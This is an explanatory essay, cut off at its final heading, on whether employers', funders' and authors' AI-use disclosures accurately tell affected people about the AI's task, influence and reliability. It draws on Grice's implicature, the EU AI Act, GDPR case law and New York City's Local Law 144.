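# Do institutions' AI-use disclosures give affected people an accurate picture?

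## What is an AI-use disclosure, and what would make it accurate?

An AI-use disclosure is a statement by an institution or an author that it used, or will use, AI in work that affects or informs other people. Employers put them on recruitment pages, grant funders in their guidance, and researchers at the end of their papers. Many are only a sentence or two long. They often name a task the AI does, and many add that a person checked the result or made the decision.

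*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Hiring* (2026), published by the employer Article, tells job applicants that the recruiting team may use AI for tasks that include writing job postings, editing emails and summarising "resumes and application questions", and that humans make all hiring decisions. An applicant who has read this knows that an AI system, probably a large language model (one trained on text, which can write, summarise and answer questions), may summarise her resume. Because the notice says "may", she does not know whether it did so in her case. She also does not know whether the recruiter will read the resume as well as the summary, how often summaries leave out something that mattered, or whether anyone misses an interview because of one. She could therefore be wrong about what information the recruiter had, even though she rightly believes that a person made the decision.

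An affected person is someone whose case an institution decides, or who relies on its work, and who did not choose the AI. Examples include an applicant, a benefits claimant and the reader of a journal article. A task label is the word or phrase a disclosure uses for what the AI did, such as "summarise". Labels vary widely in how specific they are. Barnwood Trust's *Use of AI in funding 2025* (2025), a notice from a British grant funder, uses the label "administrative tasks", which could cover anything from renaming files to condensing a proposal for the people who score it. The Trust adds that people make all scoring and funding decisions. This is an oversight statement, which states that a human reviewed the AI's output or made the final decision.

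A general notice also differs from an explanation of one decision. The notice describes how an institution handles everybody's applications, usually before anyone has applied, while the explanation tells one rejected candidate what happened to hers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, separates the two in *Transparency and safeguards*, part of its 2026 report on automated recruitment. Employers must inform people when collecting their data, and again when making a significant decision about them by solely automated means. The ICO found that many employers thought the privacy notice met both duties. One employer used a tool that scored each CV against the job profile and ranked candidates for the hiring managers. The employer told candidates in its privacy policy that screening "may be automated", and told them nothing more before or after the decision.

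### Five parts of an accurate picture

An affected person with a true idea of the AI's role would know five things:

1. that the institution used AI;
2. for which task;
3. with what influence on the outcome, that is, how often, and in whose favour, results differ from what they would have been without the AI;
4. how reliably the AI does the task, including what it tends to get wrong;
5. what she can do about it, such as correcting an error, asking for a human review or contesting the decision.

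One can judge any disclosure by how many of these it supplies. The EU AI Act, New York City's hiring law and academic journals differ in how far down the list their requirements go. Ontario's requirement stops near the top. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees must state in a public job posting if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They need not describe the system or how they use it, according to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*.

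The ICO goes further and wants employers to tell candidates how they use a tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. That covers nearly the whole list, except for a measure of influence. But the ICO did not see any employers giving out accuracy information, and in its *Key findings* it judged most of the privacy information it reviewed not specific enough to inform candidates properly. Employers can also promise the fifth item without providing it. One employer had a chatbot conduct and score first interviews and told candidates by email that they could ask for a human to step in, but it had no process for handling such requests.

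A disclosure can contain all five things and still not reach the people it affects. Another employer in the ICO's sample had a notice that disclosed automated decisions, explained candidates' rights and linked to a form for contesting the result, but the employer didn't point candidates to the notice at any stage of recruitment. A disclosure that does reach people may raise or lower their trust without making their beliefs more accurate, so a survey finding that a notice reassured applicants doesn't show that they understood the AI's role.

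### Influence as a comparison

Influence needs the most explanation because nobody can observe it in a single case. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) counts the AI as the cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. The paper's running example is a clinician who reads scans for cancer with AI help. If she misses a tumour that she would have caught alone, the AI caused the miss. If she would have missed it anyway, the AI had no influence on that patient's diagnosis, even if its output was wrong.

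An institution can estimate AI's influence by comparing groups of staff who work with and without it, since the same person can't read a scan or a resume for the first time both ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer has 50 interview places. Recruiters who read AI summaries choose 50 names, and recruiters who read the full applications choose 50. The lists share 30 names, so 20 places go to different people. Recruiters disagree with one another even without AI, so the employer also compares two groups that both read the full applications. Their lists share 42 names, so 8 places differ. Subtracting 8 from 20 leaves about 12 places, or 24% of the 50, as a rough estimate of the summaries' influence.

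The estimate can be badly wrong without the subtraction. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared human decisions in this way at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They sent 10% of the 2021 submissions to two independent committees. Across 882 papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If recruiters were that inconsistent, two groups reading full applications would choose different people for about 25 of the 50 interview places, so a gap of 20 would be no evidence that the summaries had affected the decisions.

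The figure of 12 is also rough because the subtraction assumes that ordinary disagreement and the effect of the summaries simply add up, which may not be true. Each comparison was also run only once, so chance could shift either number by several places. The way the employer expresses the result matters too. If 12 places change, 12 people lose an interview and 12 gain one. That is 24% of the interview places but only 2.4% of the applicants, so the employer could truthfully report that the summaries made no difference to more than 97% of those who applied. The count also doesn't show which applicants lose out. They might be a random handful of borderline cases, or mostly people whose summaries mention a career break but omit the explanation for it. Somebody has to look at who is on each list to find out.

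Reliability is a separate item because an AI with a large influence can produce good or bad results. In Lehner and Yeo's illustrative table for the cancer case, the AI raises the share of correct readings from 76.5% to 80%. That gain of 3.5 points comes from changing 19.5% of all readings, 11.5% for the better and 8% for the worse.

A recommendation can influence real decisions without making them more accurate. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen subset of hearings, the judge received a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. A fixed formula produces the recommendation, mainly from the person's age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings where the judge had not seen it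 and 75.5% where the judge had, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge's misclassification rate stayed the same. The judge also imposed cash bail in roughly a quarter of hearings either way, so someone who looked only at the totals would have missed the influence. A statement that a human judge decided every case would have been true whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

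This trial tested a risk score, but a summary recommends nothing, so we would need experiments on summaries to learn how far they move decisions. The arithmetic and the problem for disclosure are the same, though. "We use AI to summarise applications" is true whether the summaries moved 12 places or none.

### How a true notice can mislead

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a listener reasonably infers from a statement beyond its literal content. He argued that people can draw such inferences because they assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, which includes being as informative as the exchange needs (the maxim of quantity). In his best-known illustration, a teacher writes a reference letter for a candidate for a philosophy job, saying only that the candidate's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly.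 The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

An applicant can reason in much the same way about a hiring notice that says only that AI summarised applications. The employer knows she cares how AI affects her chances. If the AI had scored or ranked applicants, that would have been more important than summarising, and a cooperative employer would have mentioned it. So she concludes that the AI did only the clerical work of summarising. The important difference is that the teacher who wrote the reference letter breaks the maxim openly and expects the reader to notice. Grice writes that a speaker who breaks it quietly is in some cases "liable to mislead".

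An employer may also say nothing about influence because it does not know how much there is. Grice gives the example of someone planning a trip who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener can reasonably conclude that the speaker does not know the town. Similarly, an employer that has never compared lists in the way described above does not know how many places its summaries move people, and may leave influence out of its notice for that reason. The notice reads the same whichever explanation is correct.

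An institutional notice carries a weaker implicature than a remark between friends, because its writer may not be trying to cooperate with the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out that speakers often have other goals. A company may write its notice to satisfy a regulator or limit its liability, and a reader who knows this has less reason to treat silence as informative. An Ontario applicant who knew that the law demands one sentence would infer little from getting one sentence. Grice thought letter writing fitted awkwardly with the idea of a shared undertaking, although his example of the reference is a letter. How many readers actually draw the implicature from a notice is an empirical question.

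A writer can explicitly rule out a wrong inference. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but Grice noted that a speaker can cancel such an implicature, as in the *Encyclopedia*'s example, "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do". A speaker can also state the implicature outright by adding "but not all do". The AI-use statement in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a machine learning paper, does the latter. It lists what generative AI was used for (helping with code, writing tests and polishing the language) and what it was not used for (research ideas, data, and drafting the text and images), so readers don't have to guess whether AI did more than the disclosed tasks.

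Article's notice, by contrast, now rules out less. The May 2025 version of *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Hiring* said that the company's team "only uses AI to" do three listed things, none of which involved an applicant's resume, and that it did not use AI to rank resumes. By January 2026 the list had grown to include summarising resumes, "only" had become "may", and the sentence about ranking was gone. These changes don't show that Article now ranks resumes with AI, but applicants are no longer told that it doesn't and are left to infer whether it does.

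*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, by the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021), sets out for statisticians the distinctions that determine whether a misleading notice is also dishonest. A liar knowingly says something false in order to deceive, while a deliberately misleading speaker says something true in order to create a false belief. Saul adds negligent misleading, which requires no bad intention, only making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking enough care to prevent it. Her example is a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling and gives no thought to listeners who do not know that tests are in short supply.

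The official resembles an employer with a one-line AI notice, because each makes a true statement whose significance depends on a process the audience cannot see. Saul thinks that a person's position affects what counts as negligent, so a bartender who passes on a false claim about case rates may be blameless when an official who does the same is not. By that standard, an employer bears considerable responsibility, since it knows how its recruiters use the summaries and could find out how much the summaries matter.

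Some philosophers hold that misleading is a lesser wrong than lying because the listener draws the false conclusion herself. Saul disagrees, according to *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review of her book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She argues that a mugger is no less guilty because the victim walked carelessly through a dangerous area, and that the same is true of someone who misleads. The reviewer doubts the parallel because a misled listener has to form the false belief, whereas a mugging victim need not do anything to be mugged. This objection has some force between equals who can ask each other questions, but less for a job applicant, who usually has only the notice to reason from.

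## What does the EU AI Act require institutions to tell people?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires institutions to notify people when they use a high-risk AI system in a decision about them, but not every time they use AI in a decision. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Someone who receives an adverse decision involving a high-risk system can ask what role the AI played. If the company behind the system concludes that the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment, the Act requires neither the notice nor the explanation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives software that writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews as an example of such preparatory work.

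The Act's duties fall mostly on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When an employer buys software to screen resumes, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An agency that builds a tool for its own use is both.

Annex III, a list at the end of the Act, names the high-risk purposes that matter most for disclosure. They fall into eight areas, which include employment, public benefits, asylum and the courts. The entry on hiring, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter applications. (The Act also treats some AI in regulated products, such as machinery, as high-risk,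 but the notice for people subject to decisions covers only Annex III.)

### The duties to inform people

Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The employer need not name the task or say how managers will use the output. Job applicants are not yet workers, so they probably have to rely on a different paragraph.

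Article 26(11) requires deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or help make them, to tell those people that they are subject to the use of the system. An employer that uses such a system in hiring must therefore notify applicants even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The provision sets no deadline or format for the notice, and notices about police systems are covered by a separate directive on data protection in law enforcement.

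An employer that ranks applicants with AI would seem to satisfy the wording of Article 26(11) by writing on its application form, "Your application will be subject to the use of a high-risk AI system." From this notice, applicants learn the first of the five parts of an accurate picture, that the employer uses AI. The word "high-risk" also implies that the provider did not class the system as merely preparatory, but few applicants will know the Act well enough to infer this.

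Recital 93 describes a better notice. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 93*, deployers should tell people about the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes and their right to an explanation. To follow the recital, the employer in the example would have to add that the system ranks applications for interview and that rejected candidates can ask how. The notice would then cover the system's task and part of what the candidate can do about the decision.

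The right to an explanation, in Article 86, goes furthest of the four. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III (critical infrastructure excepted). The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is also subject to exceptions in other laws, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

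An explanation of the AI's role need not show how much the AI influenced the decision. The employer could truthfully write that the system gave her resume a score of 61 out of 100, that the recruiter saw the score, and that the recruiter rejected her for lack of management experience. She would know much more than the notice told her, but not whether a recruiter working without the score would have invited her. The employer would not know either unless it had compared recruiters who saw scores with recruiters who did not. Article 86 does not explicitly require this information or mention error rates, though a court might read "meaningful" as requiring some of it.

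According to EY's summary, Article 50 requires people to be told that they are interacting with an AI system or that AI generated the content in front of them.

### When the duties apply

The Act was due to apply in full to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed many of the high-risk rules. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

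The notices required by Article 26 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 now have different start dates. Article 26 is in Chapter III, Section 3, and the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* applies Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has no such postponement, so its date is still the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, as it was before the Omnibus. On this wording, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026, sixteen months before the notices are required.

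It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. An employer could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it has nothing to explain. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that legislators did not change Article 86's start date when they rewrote the timetable. No court or regulator appears to have settled the point. The applicant may also not know to ask, because the Act does not oblige the employer to tell her it used such a system until Article 26 applies.

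Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

An AI system can have a purpose listed in Annex III and still not be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making.

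The Act seems to tie the duty to inform people to the right thing, since influence on the outcome is also the third part of the accurate picture, but the provider does not have to measure that influence. Under Article 6(3), a system qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of four conditions, each describing a kind of task. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each condition and the features that would disqualify a system.

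| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example of an exempt system | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) a narrow procedural task | sorting school applications by the grade applied for | scoring or ranking, or marking material as more or less useful |
| (b) improving the result of a completed human activity | correcting the grammar of an asylum decision after the official has finished it | adding reasons, or producing a materially different result |
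| (c) detecting patterns in earlier decisions | checking past benefits decisions for inconsistencies | proposing outcomes in live cases |
| (d) a task preparatory to an assessment | pointing a benefits official to the relevant law and internal guidance | evaluating the individual case or recommending an outcome |

The Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, a preparatory task must come before the assessment, and its possible impact on the assessment must be very low. But the Commission rules out any separate test of whether a system poses a risk, so a system that meets one condition may count as posing no significant risk even if some risk remains.

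A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. In data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as work performance, health or reliability. A tool that predicts how well each applicant would do in the job is therefore always high-risk, however minor its role in hiring. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it.

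Adding human review doesn't change a system's risk class either. A system that ranks visa applicants has the same purpose whether or not an official reviews the ranking, and the Commission states that a provider can't escape the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement. How people use the output matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this one of the most significant clarifications in the draft. The Commission explains its reasoning most clearly when discussing lie detectors at borders. It warns that the output may significantly influence the official who makes the final decision, because of overreliance and automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion). An employer therefore can't replace the notice with a statement about human oversight.

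A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If the parts work together to influence individual decisions, the Commission treats them as one system. In one of its examples, an AI system calculates how often travellers on each route overstay their visas. This system is not high-risk by itself because it produces only aggregate figures. A simple rules engine, which is not AI, then applies those rates to named travellers and flags some of them for extra checks. The combination is high-risk. The same reasoning covers AI agents that carry out linked actions toward a high-risk purpose.

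The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document the system's purpose, why Annex III covers the system, which of the four conditions the system meets and why, and why the system does no profiling. The Commission's list does not include a test of whether using the system changes people's decisions. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and market surveillance authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Outsiders can in principle use the database to find exempt systems, but under Article 49 of the Act as adopted in 2024, entries for asylum and migration systems go into a section closed to the public.

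Deployers of an exempt system don't have to give the notice in Article 26, because none of the duties on deployers in Chapter III apply. People affected by the system also have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems.

### Neutral summaries of asylum interviews

Annex III includes systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The European Commission reads "help" broadly, to include early steps such as analysing what an applicant said in an interview. Under this reading, a system is high-risk if it uses the substance of a live case to prioritise issues, flag inconsistencies or recommend next steps.

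The Commission's examples of exempt preparatory tasks include transcribing interviews, translating the transcripts and producing "neutral summaries for the file", provided that the software does not advise on next steps or suggest outcomes. A summariser loses the exemption if, for example, it introduces elements that the applicant did not state, assesses her credibility or links her statements to the legal framework. A summary that reports that she left her village in March after soldiers came to the house is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it adds that this account may support a claim of political persecution.

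All three limits concern what the software adds, but summaries also leave things out. Suppose the applicant mentions that her brother belonged to a banned party, and the summary omits it. The summary contains no added information, assessment or legal citation, yet the missing sentence could be the one that mattered. The Commission is stricter about omission elsewhere in the same list, where it exempts a tool that files case documents into fixed categories only if the tool does not rank them by importance or omit any item. Summarising a long interview always involves deciding what is important enough to keep, even if the summary is described as "neutral".

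One could reasonably reply that the full transcript presumably stays on the file, so the summary hides nothing from an official who reads both. The phrase "for the file" may also suggest that the summary is meant more as a record of the interview than as a substitute for reading the transcript. But the summary's influence depends on whether asylum officials actually read the transcript, which the provider may not know when it makes its assessment. Freshfields notes that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether an asylum office changes the intended purpose if its staff gradually stop opening the transcripts.

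An LLM might occasionally put something into a summary that the applicant never said. The tool would probably still be exempt despite the limit on introducing new elements, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and providers don't intend errors. In its discussion of court transcription software, the Commission writes that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights without making the system high-risk, and the same reasoning probably applies to summarisers.

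The Commission treats courts differently. Software that transcribes recordings of hearings is not on the high-risk list, but the Commission adds that this "could be different" if an AI system goes on to summarise or select the key arguments for use in the judge's decision. It also says that a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects of sources and summarises them for a judge is likely to be high-risk. Picking out "key arguments" involves more judgement than condensing an interview, which partly explains the contrast. Even so, the asylum official and the judge would both be reading an AI's selection from what someone said, and a bad selection is at least as serious for a person who may be deported.

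The draft's hiring examples do not include a tool that summarises resumes. The closest example is a system that recognises and organises information in CVs and puts it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission exempts this system as having no material impact on selection. It calls the task procedural but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake. A system that produces "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" is high-risk. A resume summary could fall into either category. A list of past jobs and dates resembles the database, while a summary that reads "experienced manager, limited technical depth" evaluates the applicant and is arguably profiling.

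Even the database's exemption is less clear-cut than it looks. In a nearby example, the Commission classifies as high-risk a recruitment agency's tool that searches its CV database for people who meet set criteria and produces a shortlist. But if the exempt database fails to record an applicant's welding certificate, a recruiter who searches for welders will not see her, much as if a shortlisting tool had left her out.

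The asylum and CV examples may still change, because no final version of the guidelines appears to be out as of early December 2026. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, was still describing them as draft guidance in August. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation and are not binding, although Freshfields expects them to shape market practice and supervision.

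### What data protection law adds

An institution that uses an exempt system still has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an institution to tell people what it does with their data and for what purposes. Article 13 covers data collected from the person herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. Article 15 lets her ask for the information later. An employer therefore has to tell an applicant that it processes her resume to assess her application, but it probably doesn't have to mention AI.

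The GDPR requires much more when a decision is fully automated. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Articles 13 to 15 require institutions that make such decisions to disclose this, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. If the institution relies on a contract or on consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The word "solely" matters because a decision does not seem to qualify if a recruiter reads an AI summary before making it.

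The EU Court of Justice has limited how easily institutions can rely on that word. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, and the company declined to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied a number and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 (case C-634/21) the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Without this ruling, people could have been left with no explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed them one because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not have given them one because it did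 not know how the score worked.

The SCHUFA test depends on how people use the output in practice, whereas Article 6(3) depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Whether the test could apply to summaries is uncertain. An official who relies entirely on a summary arguably draws on it as strongly as a bank does on a score. But a low score more or less settles the loan application, while a summary leaves the official to decide what follows from it. The judgment also concerned a probability value about a person, which a neutral summary does not contain.

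Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what an institution has to explain once the right applies. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an unfavourable automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

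Like the measure of influence in the previous section, the suggested explanation is a comparison, but it changes the facts about the customer instead of removing the system. From "With two fewer late payments you would have passed", the customer learns which facts about them affected the system's result, but not whether the company would have accepted them without the system. This explanation is probably more useful than the measure of influence to someone who wants to contest or improve a result, and the company can produce it for a single case.

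Article 86 applies even when a person makes the decision based on a high-risk system's output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. Neither law gives an asylum applicant a specific right to learn how an AI summary exempt from the high-risk rules affected an official's decision.

### Should preparatory systems be exempt from notice?

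The European Commission defends the exemption as proportionate, arguing that only some AI systems in sensitive areas carry serious risks and that the Act should not burden the rest unnecessarily. Some of its examples are persuasive, such as an employer using AI to schedule interviews, confirm an applicant's bar membership in an official register, or send an email acknowledging an application. High-risk status would require human oversight, monitoring and storage of logs for at least six months, as well as conformity checks for the provider, which is a lot to demand of a scheduling tool.

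Proportionality is a weaker argument for exempting systems from the notice than from the other high-risk duties. Telling applicants that AI summarised their interviews takes almost no effort, but the Act includes the notice among the duties for high-risk systems, so a system exempt from the more demanding duties is exempt from the notice too. Legislators could have required a notice for exempt systems without requiring the rest.

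The better argument against doing so is notice fatigue. If every form mentioned AI, people would probably stop reading the notices, as many have with cookie banners, and a warning that software had ranked them would look the same as a note about calendar software. On this view, notices are more useful when they are rare, but the draft guidelines contain no evidence about how readers behave.

Fatigue also seems a better reason to leave out scheduling tools than to leave out summaries of testimony. The exemption uses the kind of task a system does as a guide to its influence. An applicant does the same when she reads "summarise" and concludes that the AI did clerical work, and both inferences may be wrong. In the invented example of the employer with 50 interview places, the summaries changed who got about 12 of them. A provider could call that tool preparatory without having run the comparison,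 and experiments suggest that AI summaries can shift readers' judgements. The UK Home Office, which the Act does not cover, has already tried such summaries on asylum interviews.

Providers also have a commercial interest in the result of their own assessment. Supervisors can correct them, but only if someone suspects a mistake, and the people best placed to notice one, such as an asylum applicant whose summary left out her brother, may not know that a summary exists. From December 2027, an applicant who knows the Act could also reasonably take the lack of a notice to mean that no AI system had any real influence on her case, when the provider had only classed its software as preparatory.

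## What do job applicants learn under New York City's hiring law?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has checked within the past year how its results differ by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

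The law doesn't forbid biased tools. Its supporters expected applicants to use the notices and audits to decide where to apply, which would push employers towards fairer software. An applicant gets this information only if the employer's software counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).

### Which tools count

Under the law, an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines these words narrowly. The tool must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. Software that only converts a resume from PDF or transcribes an interview does not count.

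The rule does not mention summaries. A prose summary of a resume is neither a score nor a ranking, so an employer could reasonably conclude that the law does not cover a tool that only summarises. The law might cover the tool if its summaries included a phrase such as "strong fit", which looks like a classification.

The employer must also use the output in at least one of these ways:

- it relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
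- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The law covers screening at any point in the hiring process. Suppose an employer's AI tool scores applicants out of 100, and the employer rejects everyone below 60 before a recruiter reads any applications. The law applies because the employer relies solely on the score at that stage, even though a manager later chooses whom to hire.

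Suppose the employer instead adds up three marks out of 10: the AI's score, a recruiter's rating of the resume and a mark for experience. The AI's score counts for a third of the total, no more than either of the others. Unless the employer also uses the score to overrule people, the tool is not an AEDT, and the employer need not have it audited or notify applicants. If the score counted for 34% and the other marks for 33% each, the employer would have to do both, so two employers using the same software can have different duties.

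A criterion's weight is also a poor guide to its influence on the outcome. If the recruiter gives almost every applicant a 6 for the resume and a 5 for experience, while the AI's scores range from 2 to 9, the AI's scores largely determine who ranks highest. The employer could truthfully call the AI one input among several, even though the shortlist would be quite different without it.

Many recruiters probably never assign explicit weights, which makes the test even harder to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about the Wright study, points out that a hiring manager might pay most attention to the AI's output, and that it is unclear how anyone would know. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, writes that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the "predominant role", and describes state bills that would close this loophole. Wright and colleagues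 see a possible benefit in the narrow definition because it may encourage employers to rely less on these tools. But an employer can also escape the law by describing its process differently.

### What the notice contains

Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools*, an employer must give at least ten business days' notice before using such a tool to assess a candidate who lives in the city. The employer must tell the candidate that it will use the tool and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. It must also publish the type and source of the tool's data and how long it keeps them, or provide this information within 30 days of a written request.

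The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains who is not covered by these duties. The job must have some connection to an office in the city, and the candidate must live there, so an employer need not notify a New Jersey resident who applies for a job in Manhattan. An employer also need not notify someone whose profile an AI tool passed over in a resume bank, because she has not applied for a specific position.

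The employer can post one notice on the careers section of its website, without mentioning a particular job or contacting applicants individually, and start using the tool ten business days later on applicants for any position. Someone who finds a vacancy months later therefore gets no waiting period, and she may never see the notice if she applies through a job board.

A notice that meets the requirements could read: "We use an automated employment decision tool to assess applicants' technical skills, work history and written communication. To request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, email us." An applicant learns that the employer uses AI and what the AI assesses, which is more than she would learn from "AI may be used in recruitment". She does not learn whether the tool ranks, scores or rejects her. If she knew the city's rule, she could infer that the tool's output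 probably counts for more than anything else in the hiring decision, but very few applicants will know the rule.

The offer of an alternative process is weaker than it sounds, because employers need not provide one under the city's rule. A candidate has only a right to ask, unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles her to an accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

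### The impact ratio

The published audit summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how often the tool selected them. It also gives an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the tool advances 30 from group A and 50 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so group A's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, and group B's is 1.0. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination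 still apply.

An applicant from group A who reads this figure learns that the tool advanced people in her group 60% as often as people in group B. Her own chance of advancing may not be 30%, since it depends on her qualifications and the job. She also can't tell why the rates differ. The tool might penalise a trait that is irrelevant to the job but more common in group A, or fewer applicants in group A might have the experience the job requires.

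The ratio compares two groups that both faced the AI, so it doesn't measure the AI's influence on the outcome or show whether an applicant would do better without it. If recruiters working alone would have advanced 25 people from group A and 50 from group B, their ratio would be 0.5, and the tool would have narrowed the gap. Wright and colleagues criticise the law for not requiring figures on human reviewers, because candidates deciding whether to ask for one have no human figures to compare with the tool's.

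A tool can have a perfect impact ratio without being accurate. A tool that advanced half of each group at random would score 1.0, the same as one that reliably picked the best half of each.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can hide large differences among the highest scorers. If 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are from group B, nobody from group A gets an interview.

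The ratios are unstable for small groups. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. One more woman above the median would raise it to about 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an applicant from a very small group may find no ratio for that group.

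### What the published audits show

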